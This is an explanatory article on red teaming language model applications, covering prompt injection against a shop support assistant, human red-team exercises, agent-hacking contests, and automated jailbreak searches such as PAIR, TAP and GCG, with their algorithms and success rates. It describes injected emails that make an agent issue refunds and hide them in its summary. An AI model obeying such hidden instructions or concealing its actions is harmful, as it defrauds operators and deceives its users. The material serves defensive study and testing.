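# Red teaming language model applications: human testing, automated attacks and the assessment of social harms

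## What it means to red team a language model application

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, which it has learned to do from a very large body of writing. An application is what a company builds around such a model, including the instructions it gives the model, the documents and databases it connects, the tools it lets the model use, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the people who use it. Red teaming an application means deliberately searching for inputs or situations that make it fail, on behalf of the people responsible for it, so that they can fix the failures before someone else finds them. The searcher may be a person or another program. The model or application being tested is called the target.

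### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game from early nineteenth-century Prussia in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian army and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States in simulations it ran for the US government. The US military was using "red team" as a formal term by the 1960s, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes the technique as having some of one's own forces play the enemy and probe the defences for weak points.

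Computer security specialists borrowed both the name and the method. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency used red teams to test its classified systems. After the September 2001 attacks, the exercises broadened, and a red team might talk its way past a receptionist as well as break into a network.

Red teaming spread to AI later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red team exercises for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs crafted to fool a trained model. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise to that point. In October 2023, a US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing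 effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". Feffer and colleagues find this wording strikingly vague. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the US standards agency NIST (2025) kept most of the definition in its own glossary.

### A shop assistant, taken apart

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that customers talk to in a chat window on the shop's website. For the shop's staff, the assistant also reads customers' emails in the support inbox, looks up their orders, writes replies and can issue refunds. The shop did not train the model. It rents access from the model's developer over an API, a connection through which one program sends requests to another. This is common, and the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) warns that renting even a well-tested model in this way does not make the system around it secure.

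| Part | In the shop assistant | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose model from an outside developer | Little. Some of its training text came from public web pages, which an attacker could have altered |
| Developer instructions | The shop's "system prompt": refund only what the returns policy covers, never show one customer's details to another | Outsiders cannot edit it, but they can try to override it or get the assistant to reveal it |
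| Retrieved documents | Customers' emails, product reviews, the returns policy | Everything in the emails and reviews, nothing in the policy |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, outgoing email | Outsiders cannot call them, but their text can lead the model to call them. Order records also contain text that customers typed, such as delivery notes |
| Filters | A safeguard classifier, meaning a separate model that blocks dangerous inputs or outputs | Outsiders cannot switch it off, but they can reword a message until it passes |
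| Users | Customers in the chat window, staff at the inbox | Customers choose every word they type. A stranger can also trick a user into pasting in a prepared text |

An outsider can therefore write into several parts of the application without breaking into anything. This is dangerous because the software joins the system prompt, the documents and tool results it has fetched, and the user's message into one sequence of text, from which the model produces its reply. The shop means the system prompt as instructions and the fetched material as information, but the model receives both in the same sequence. The software can tag each piece with its source, but the tags are also text in that sequence, and the model has only its training to separate an instruction from a passage that merely contains one. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old weakness of websites in which text typed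 into a form runs as a database command.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a customer might coax a shop's chatbot into giving instructions for making a weapon. This breaks a rule that the model's developer tried to build in by training, but it doesn't lose the shop money or break its refund rules.

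Direct prompt injection is user text that overrides the instructions of the application's developer, here the shop. For example, a customer could use *u*, the text typed in the chat window, to get the assistant to ignore the returns policy and refund goods the customer has kept. General-purpose models have no built-in rule about this shop's refunds, so the model's safety training may not be triggered.

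Indirect prompt injection works through *d*. The attacker hides instructions in data that the application will read, and somebody else runs the application. In the shop, a fraudster sends the support inbox an email that looks like an ordinary complaint but also contains instructions for the assistant. An employee innocently asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and may never see those instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea and demonstrated it on real products. They found that when Bing Chat, in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, read the page a user was viewing, instructions on the page could steer it even if they were invisible to the user. They also pointed out that an assistant that reads and sends email could spread an injection from one inbox to the next, like a computer worm.

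Organisations use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. NIST classes a jailbreak as a user's attack on restrictions placed on a model's outputs, while the Japan AI Safety Institute lists role-play and similar tricks, which many people would call jailbreaks, under direct prompt injection. A single input can also fit both categories, since an email may carry an injection meant to extract forbidden content. For the shop, it is usually more useful to ask which rule the attack breaks and which part of the application it came through than which label applies.

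### Who attacks, and with what access

A threat model specifies who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and what they can change. NIST sorts attackers' aims into disrupting a service, making it act against its purpose, extracting private information, and getting around restrictions on its use. It separately lists what attackers may control, including the messages they send, the documents the application reads, the training data and the model itself.

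One threat model for the shop is a customer with a single genuine order who wants a refund without returning the goods. This person can chat and send emails, and knows only what the assistant's replies reveal. Another threat model is a former employee who remembers the system prompt and knows which refunds go through without a human check. An assistant could resist the customer but quickly fail against the employee, so a test result means little unless it is reported with the threat model.

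An attacker with black-box access sees only the target's outputs. An attacker with white-box access also sees the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. There are many levels of access between these two. The shop's own red team will usually have one of them, because it cannot see inside the rented model but can read the system prompt and the code of every tool. Giving testers more access than a real attacker would have is often sensible, because it brings the test closer to the worst case.

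### Two kinds of goal

Everything so far has assumed an adversary. A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets an adversary break a stated rule, for example on access, secrecy or permitted actions, and the fraudulent refund email exploits one. A social harm is harm to people or groups from what a system says or does, and it can arise in ordinary use without an attacker. For example, the assistant might offer less generous settlements to customers who write in imperfect English. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) observes that the field's framing still comes largely from its adversarial roots. That framing suits the refund email better than the settlement example, which involves no attacker. Some institutions nonetheless use the term "red teaming" mainly for testing whether models produce harmful content. *Red teaming for gen AI harms*, from the UK communications regulator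 Ofcom, describes the method as attacking a model with a range of prompts to see whether it can generate such content.

### The basic loop

Published procedures divide the work into different numbers of steps. The Japan AI Safety Institute has fifteen steps, and a manual from OWASP, a software security foundation, has eight phases. The procedures share a short underlying loop, similar to the one that Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) describe for automated systems in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*.

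1. **Choose a goal.** The red team writes down a failure that it wants to bring about, such as "the assistant refunds an order that the returns policy does not cover". Goals that concern people's treatment need different preparation ("How the method changes when the concern is social harm", "What social-harm red-teaming exercises have found").
2. **Generate an attack.** Somebody writes the email, or a program does. People bring knowledge and invention ("How human red teams work"). Software can try variations by the thousand ("Automated search for prompts that break a model") or learn from its successes ("Training models to attack by reinforcement learning"). Each finds things that the other misses ("Human and automated red teams compared").
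3. **Run the target.** The team sends the email to a copy of the assistant connected to a dummy payment system. Trying the same text on the bare model would be easier, but a bare model has no refunds to give ("Testing the whole application for security vulnerabilities").
4. **Judge the result.** A person, a model or a program decides whether the attack succeeded. For the refund, the place to look is the payment log, since the assistant may announce a refund that it never issued, or issue one without mentioning it. For an insulting or biased reply there is no log to consult ("Judging attacks and measuring success rates").
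5. **Record and repair.** The team keeps the email, the reply, the tool calls and the version of everything involved. The shop changes something, and the team attacks again ("Turning findings into fixes and release decisions").

The fourth step usually feeds back into the second. If the assistant declines the refund but mentions that damaged goods are an exception, the attacker's next email will describe damaged goods. An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it in this way, and static if it replays a fixed set of prompts regardless of the target's answers.

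Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which complicates every step of the loop. The same email can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, and an attack that works one time in twenty will usually look harmless if it is tried only once. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore advises testers to decide what counts as success for each attack and how many times to repeat it. It also cautions that real attackers may still succeed even if all of a red team's attacks fail (see "What red teaming can and cannot show").

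### Neighbouring kinds of test

A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every system and reports a score, so developers can compare systems and easily repeat the test after each change. But the questions don't adapt to the answers, and whoever wrote them had to think of the failure first. Purpura and colleagues note that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, was vulnerable to attacks in languages with little text available for training, because its safety training had not included such attacks. A list of English prompts would have missed this however long it was. Public benchmarks also don't contain this particular shop's returns policy. Red teaming and benchmarking can still inform each other. Feffer and colleagues note that one developer's red teaming exercise ended in the release of 38,961 attacks for others to use in testing their models. Once published, such a collection is itself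 a fixed set of questions and has the same limits as other benchmarks.

The boundary with penetration testing is harder to draw. In a penetration test, security experts try to break into a computer system and report the ways in. Feffer and colleagues say the difference is that a red team starts from a model of the adversary. With language models, the two also differ in what counts as a flaw. A conventional test of the shop would check that the refund service rejects requests without valid credentials, and the service would pass. But the assistant has valid credentials, and the fraudster's email changes what the assistant asks the service to do without ever reaching the service itself.

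AI and cybersecurity specialists have each tended to overlook the other's part of this problem. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the scanning or conventional exploitation that a security team would start with. Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming, because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. Others reply that AI systems differ in kind from software, and that borrowing cybersecurity's structure during a period of rapid change would impose the wrong one. The refund email supports Sinha and colleagues on testing, because it succeeds only through the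 model and the payment software together.

The analogy with ordinary software holds less well for repairs. A programmer can often close a conventional security hole by changing a few lines of code, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. The shop may have to accept that hostile text can steer its model, and limit what the model is able to do. Setting those limits involves questioning the plan as well as the defences, as the original military exercise did. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start before anything is built, by asking whether the design makes sense. For the shop, that means asking whether an assistant that reads mail from strangers should be able to pay out money at all.

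## How human red teams work

The simplest way to red team an application is to ask people to misuse it and record what happens. Suppose the online shop wants to test its support assistant this way before launch. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises such exercises, and the shop could follow roughly the same order.

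### An exercise from start to finish

The shop first decides what to test. For each area of concern, Ahmad and colleagues ask what the risk is, who would suffer from it and who or what would cause it. For the refund tool, the answer might be that a customer without a valid claim takes money from the shop. The answers also help determine whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people, so it needed different testers. The shop might recruit someone who has investigated returns fraud and speakers of its customers' main languages.

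Then the shop chooses which version to give the testers. Attacking a model before it has any safeguards can show early on what it is capable of, but many of the findings won't apply to the finished product. Tests on the launched product are the most realistic, but by then customers are using it too. A copy of the finished product with a dummy payment system is a reasonable compromise.

The testers also need written instructions that describe the system, the risks to focus on and the format for their reports. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that instructions for people often include a list of things not to do. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

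The interface also affects how testers work. A copy of the customers' chat window encourages testers to behave like customers. API access lets those who can program send many messages quickly. OpenAI has also used a screen that shows several replies to the same prompt side by side, which is useful because the replies vary.

The attack then usually takes several turns. The tester adapts the story to the assistant's answers and follows each concession with a slightly larger request. If the conversation stops making progress, the tester may start a new one, because the model processes the whole conversation each time it replies and an early refusal can influence its later answers.

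Finally, the tester files the conversation with a category, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. The company must then decide which reports describe real failures. Ahmad and colleagues call this a key challenge, partly because testers report behaviour that no existing policy covers. For example, red teamers testing the voice mode of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI used the red teamers' recordings to build a safeguard against this and a test for it.

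### Open exploration and set goals

OpenAI lets testers choose what to try when it wants to discover new risks, and specifies the topics, threat models and report format when it wants more structured results. Open-ended testing is better for finding unexpected problems, such as the imitated voice. If the shop sets goals for its testers, it can check whether each one tried to get an undeserved refund and compare results from month to month.

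The wording of the instructions can affect the results. Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real human exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. A language model acting as the attacker then wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions and tried them on five targets. The level of detail made a modest difference. When the instructions named a broad area such as physical harm, 18.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 16.1% for a narrower area and 17.3% for one specific harm. Examples seemed to matter more. When the instructions included worked examples, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4% when they didn't.

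The result for examples is less certain than it seems, because the five originals differed in more than whether they had examples. People may also respond to instructions differently from the attacker model. But the experiment still gives the shop a reason to be cautious if its testers find few problems, since the assistant may be robust or the instructions may have directed the testers to the wrong things. Feffer and colleagues therefore want organisations to publish their instructions, or at least describe them, alongside any success rate.

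### Who does the attacking

| Form | Who attacks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Employees | Can start early and see company secrets | May share the designers' assumptions, and has a stake in the result |
| Outside experts | Specialists in a field, language or region | Knowledge the company lacks, and more independence | Expensive, and they need access to an unreleased product |
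| Crowdworkers | People who do small paid tasks online | Many attacks in a short time | The company rarely knows what they are expert in |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who finds a flaw that qualifies for a reward | The company pays only for results | Little control over what people test, and little record of failed attempts |
| Public contest | Hundreds or thousands of people competing for prizes | Many styles of attack on many models | Effort goes where the prizes are |

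Companies often combine these forms. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that an in-house team test first, so that outsiders know where to concentrate. They also mention a drawback, that early access to a model gives outsiders a head start on rivals in their own research or business. Bounties can target a single defence, as Anthropic's did with its safeguard classifiers ("Turning findings into fixes and release decisions").

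### The founding study

Much later work builds on an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2022. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to chat with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The workers chose their own topics and decided what counted as harmful. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the worse one. This gave them two chances per turn to get a harmful reply, and the researchers used their choices to train a preference model, which scores replies for harmlessness. At the end of each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

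The workers did not know which model they were attacking. There were three sizes, of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, or weights, and four types:

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to show it the format;
- the same model with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless;
- a model that used rejection sampling, which means that it wrote sixteen replies and the preference model picked out the two least harmful;
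- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), here meaning that it had learned to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

The workers made 38,961 attacks and counted about 35% of them as successes. Rejection sampling was the best defense, although Ganguli and colleagues thought this was partly because its replies tended to be evasive. The fourteen sample conversations hardly helped, which was surprising because they had reduced toxic output in Anthropic's earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts. The results probably differed because those prompts were less hostile than the messages of a person trying to cause trouble.

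In the preference model's scores, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types did not. This is the study's best-known finding, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear effect of size. The preference model's scores also favored the RLHF models from the start, because RLHF had trained them to score well with a preference model.

People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated it on the same scale the attackers had used. Agreement among reviewers and attackers was 0.32 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49 (see "Judging attacks and measuring success rates").

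### Two contests on AI agents

By 2025, many red teams were attacking agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April of that year. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Contestants attacked agents in simulated jobs, without knowing which models they were attacking. One agent was a medical clerk that could look up only the current patient's records, and contestants tried to get it to reveal another patient's. In other scenarios, contestants could write only one piece of the data the agent would read, such as an event description in a list of search results.

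Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later Gray Swan contest that covered only indirect attacks and judged them more strictly. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user no hint of it in its final reply. In the shop example, the fraudster's email would have to trigger the refund and also get the agent to leave it out of its summary of the morning's mail.

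| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

Zou and colleagues themselves report a success rate of 12.7%, because they divide by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The two kinds of attack had partly different goals, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the shop should worry more about attacks hidden in incoming emails than about those typed into its chat window.

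Contestants broke every model in both contests. In the first, they got each model to break its rules repeatedly, in every category of behaviour they targeted. In the second, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Contestants achieved 13 of the 37 scored goals against Opus 4.5 and all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, and Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training mattered more.

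Real attackers' success rates would differ from these. Unlike a stranger emailing the shop, contestants in the second contest could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for. Gray Swan also asked for filters to be off. On the other hand, each attack had only one turn to work. Most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have changed how vulnerable they were to injection.

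An attack transfers if it also works on a model it was not written for. To measure this, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much more vulnerable model from Alibaba, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues saw the same asymmetry and found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

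Some attacks worked in other scenarios and on other models with only small changes. In the second contest, one template, which presented the situation to the agent as a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A fraudster could therefore develop an attack on another company's assistant and try it on the shop's. It would not always work, since many attacks that had succeeded once failed on a second run against the same model.

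### What testers do

Interviews are a better source than contest statistics on how red teamers work. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models and asked them to demonstrate an attack on a shared screen. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The group included professors, a penetration tester and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. A few attacked models for a living, but most did it in their own time because they were curious or found it fun. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody did it.

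The amateurs usually spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack and improvised their strategy. Inie and colleagues identified 35 techniques, which they sorted into five families. Four of these involve changing the language or encoding of a request, using persuasion that would work on a person, inventing a world with different rules, and turning the request into a story or a role. The fifth involves exploiting the way models work, for example by asking for new replies until a bad one appears.

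Some testers were more systematic. One made a grid of attack methods against attributes such as race, gender and age, and worked through the combinations to see where the model failed most. Others wrote the target model's hidden instructions themselves, which let them check whether any instructions it appeared to leak were real or made up.

The testers learned mainly from each other, through social media and group chats. One professional team tried a method from academic research on its first system, but on the next ones it went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. Most of those interviewed kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should. This is a serious problem for a company, because developers kept changing the models and a prompt that worked one week often failed the next. Without a record, the company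 cannot rerun an old attack to check whether its repair worked.

### Cost, coverage and incentives

Human testing is expensive. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that they paid their crowdworkers at least $60,000, about $1.50 per attack, and that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Smaller organisations may not be able to afford this. Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning the testers' best prompts into automated tests, which a company can repeat cheaply after every change. They also expect software to take over some of the routine attacks, so that people can concentrate on the difficult ones ("Human and automated red teams compared"). But the difficult attacks will cost more, because judging whether an answer is dangerous takes more expertise as models improve.

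A large set of attacks can still have big gaps. Ganguli and colleagues found no requests for malicious software among their 38,961 attacks, even though their models had been trained partly on computer code. Anthropic staff also discovered a kind of role-play attack that was missing from the set. Ganguli and colleagues think it is worth giving testers a list of known risks as well as letting them explore freely. A list alone would not be enough, since their reviewers had twenty labels to choose from and still often picked "Other".

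The gaps depend partly on who takes part. About 50 of the 324 crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Among the 115 who answered a survey, nobody was under 25 and about two thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population. In the second agent contest, the four templates that worked in the most scenarios each came from a single person, so the results might have been different if those four people had not taken part. Inie and colleagues approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. OpenAI tries to vary its testers' professions, languages, ages and locations, which matters especially in exercises on bias and culture ("What social-harm red-teaming exercises have found"). But a varied group can still lack expertise. Some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs, and Ganguli and colleagues could not know whether those workers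 were able to tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. They suggest working with specialist organisations, or letting workers flag attacks that need an expert to judge.

How people are paid affects what they look for. Most of the crowdworkers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some of them reused one request for an insult, changing the target group and letters each time. Hourly pay removes the incentive to do this, and Anthropic paid the workers who reviewed the conversations by the hour.

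Contest prizes encourage another kind of shortcut, in which contestants satisfy the judge without achieving the goal. In the first agent contest, one goal was to get an agent to write in French, which its instructions prohibited. A contestant asked it to repeat "week-end" a hundred times, and the automated judge accepted the result. Another goal was to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. A contestant convinced the agent that the insulin was ten times stronger than usual, so it charged ten times the price, believing this was fair. Contestants could appeal, with a human judge making the final decision, but they had no reason to appeal a success they didn't deserve. Zou and colleagues found these cases by reading a sample of entries, and used a stricter judge when they selected attacks for later tests.

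Organisers can also use the rules to spread out contestants' effort. The first contest gave separate prizes for speed, for the number of successes and for being first to break a model. The second gave the models random names, different for each contestant, so that people could not all concentrate on a famous one. Most models in the second contest attracted between 130 and 160 attackers.

### Distress

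Red teamers spend their working hours trying to produce material that most people would avoid. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) cites evidence that repeated exposure to such material has psychologically harmed crowdworkers and content moderators. Red teaming adds a strain that moderators don't face, because red teamers have to think up the abuse themselves and play the abuser. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups, who may have to coax a model into attacking people like themselves.

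After consulting professionals who had managed this kind of work, Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content in advance, let them avoid topics they found upsetting and encouraged breaks. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with each other and the researchers. In a survey, reviewers rated how upset they felt at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it comes from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, all of them reviewers.

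*When Testing AI Tests Us* borrows further ideas from other professions that involve playing a part, including a routine for stepping out of the role after each session and presenting the work as part of a larger effort to protect the public. It also calls for more secure employment, which may be harder to get. Some companies offer professional red teamers counselling through employee assistance programmes, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes several obstacles, including stigma and a shortage of therapists. Checking on workers' wellbeing can also turn into surveillance, and an employer that finds serious harm increases its own legal risk. Support from other red teamers may be among the most effective remedies, but freelancers who work alone have few colleagues to provide it.

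Automation can reduce the number of people who have to write attacks, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* warns that it may also make the remaining human work less visible and draw money away from support for the people who do it. People still have to check the output. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment on instructions, language models wrote all the attacks, but the researchers who reviewed the results had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

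## Automated search for prompts that break a model

A person attacking the shop's assistant writes an email, reads the reply and changes the email. A program can do this thousands of times, but somebody must first decide which emails it may try, how it will judge whether one is better than another and how it will get from one attempt to the next. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, describes automated attacks as search problems with these three parts, which it calls the state space, the search goal and the search operation. Some attackers also change the weights of the model that writes the attacks ("Training models to attack by reinforcement learning"), but a search can achieve a lot without that.

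### Space, goal and operation

The search space is usually either whole prompts or suffixes. A suffix is a short string that the attacker adds to the end of an unchanged request. Suffixes are attractive because the same one may work on many requests.

An automated search needs a goal against which to score candidate prompts. The obvious goal is the failure itself, such as a refund that the returns policy does not cover. But almost all early attempts fail, and a yes-or-no score gives a near miss the same zero as a hopeless attempt, so it doesn't help choose what to try next. Many methods therefore use a finer scale or a proxy goal, something easier to measure that tends to accompany success. One proxy is whether the reply begins by agreeing to the request. Another is how well the prompt disguises the request, although Lin and colleagues warn that the link between complicated wording and success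 varies considerably from model to model.

The operation produces the next candidate. A language model can rewrite the last candidate, or a program can splice two together. An attacker with access to the target model's weights can also calculate which words are worth changing. A designer can often swap one of the three parts and keep the others. The shop's red team could search the emails a customer might send, take an entry in the dummy payment log as its goal, and use any operation that does not need the rented model's weights.

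### Rewriting a prompt after each refusal

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, comes closest to what a human tester does. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, paired the target with an attacker model, a second language model that writes the attacks. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The attacker model receives the goal and instructions to use one of three approaches: logical argument, an appeal to authority or role-play. It writes a short assessment of what to improve, and then a prompt.
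2. The software sends the prompt to the target in a new conversation.
3. A judge, which is another model, decides whether the reply achieves the goal. If it does, the search ends.
4. Otherwise the software adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker model's history and returns to the first step.

The attacker model receives the full history of the search, while the target receives only the latest prompt. The attacker can therefore use a refusal to revise its next prompt, and the target answers that prompt with no record of having refused. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these searches in parallel and stopped each after three rounds, so PAIR sent the target at most 30 × 3 = 90 prompts per goal. They found that many short searches generally worked better than a few long ones.

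PAIR achieved 73 of 100 harmful goals against Google's Gemini Pro and 48 against GPT-4, but only 4 against Meta's Llama 2 and none against Anthropic's Claude 2. These models are from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are out of date, but later methods still start from PAIR's algorithm.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) identified two weaknesses in PAIR. The parallel searches all start from the same conversation, so many of their first prompts use nearly the same trick. The attacker model also tends to write prompts that stray from the goal. In the shop, an email meant to extract an undeserved refund might turn into a polite question about the returns policy, which the assistant would readily answer. Once a prompt has gone off topic, the next one is more likely to do so too.

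Their own method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), explores several lines of attack at once and drops the bad ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of every prompt that survived the previous round.
2. An evaluator model deletes variations that no longer ask for the same thing.
3. The software sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
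4. The software keeps the highest-scoring prompts, up to a fixed number, and discards the others.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, which carries a limited number of the best candidates from each round to the next.

Three settings determine the most prompts that TAP can send. The branching factor *b* is the number of variations per prompt, the width *w* is the number of prompts that survive a round, and the depth *d* is the number of rounds. If the evaluator deletes nothing as off topic and no attack succeeds, the total is

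$$Q_{\max}=\sum_{i=1}^{d} b\cdot\min(b^{\,i-1},\,w)$$

Mehrotra and colleagues used *b* = 4, *w* = 10 and *d* = 10. The first round starts from one prompt and sends 4. The second starts from those 4 and sends 16. Ten of them survive, so the third round and every later round send 40. The total is 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340. Their printed sum includes one extra round, which brings it to 380, and they also quote the simpler upper bound *b* × *w* × *d* = 400.

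In practice, TAP usually stopped much sooner. On GPT-4, it achieved 90% of 50 goals with an average of 29 prompts, while PAIR achieved 60% with an average of 40. TAP again failed at almost every goal on Llama 2, and on Claude 3 Opus it achieved 60% with an average of 116 prompts. Each goal cost less than three dollars on the commercial models.

Mehrotra and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without branching, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% of goals to 48%, even though they ran this version 40 times per goal and counted a goal as achieved if any run succeeded. Without the off-topic check, success fell to 72% and the average number of prompts rose from 22.5 to 55.4. The check may raise the success rate because only ten prompts are kept each round, and off-topic prompts can displace relevant ones.

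The shop could replace the evaluator's score in TAP with the payment log, but the log shows only whether money moved. A graded score would guide the search better. For example, the shop could give a prompt a few points if the assistant looks up the order, and a few more if it opens the refund tool.

### Searching token by token

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) leaves a harmful request unchanged and searches for a suffix to add to it, which need not be readable. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for suffixes of 20 tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>90</sup> different suffixes, far too many to try at random.

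GCG's proxy goal is to make the target begin its reply with a chosen opening that agrees to the request and restates it. The search minimises the negative log-probability of that opening, called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(y\mid x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{H}\log p(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Here *x* is the whole input, including the suffix, and *y* is the chosen opening, which has *H* tokens. A lower loss means the target is more likely to produce the opening. For a ten-token opening, the loss would be about 6.9 if the target gave each token a probability of 0.5, and about 1.05 if it gave each a probability of 0.9.

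Zou and colleagues looked for a suffix that makes a model begin its answer with "Sure" and a restatement of the request, relying on the model's tendency to continue as it has begun. They didn't target a complete harmful answer because a request can have many such answers, and no single one is the right target. The opening needs to restate the request because a suffix could otherwise produce "Sure" by changing the subject, for example by getting the model to agree to tell a joke.

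The search then repeats a loop 500 times:

1. For each of the 20 positions in the suffix, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token there. Use it to list the 256 replacement tokens that should lower the loss most.
2. Choose 512 of the resulting 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps at random.
3. Run the target on each of the 512 altered suffixes and calculate the actual loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss.

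The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The gradient narrows the choice of swaps, and testing shows which ones help. The testing takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 runs of the model, compared with PAIR's maximum of 90 prompts.

The first step requires white-box access, since computing the gradient requires the target's weights. An attacker who lacks them can run the search on open models and hope that the suffix transfers to the closed one. To make transfer more likely, Zou and colleagues summed the loss over 25 requests and up to four open models, so that the search favoured suffixes that worked on all of them. They tried four of these suffixes on 388 new requests and counted a request as a success if any suffix worked. The success rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. OpenAI's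 models may have been easier to attack because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

Transfer was unreliable even then. As the search went on, success on closed models rose and then declined, although the loss on the open models did not get worse. The suffix was overfitting, or coming to depend on peculiarities of the models it was optimised on. When Mehrotra and colleagues tried GCG attacks optimised on Vicuna against later versions of the closed models, none of the 50 worked on GPT-4. They suspect OpenAI's updates were responsible.

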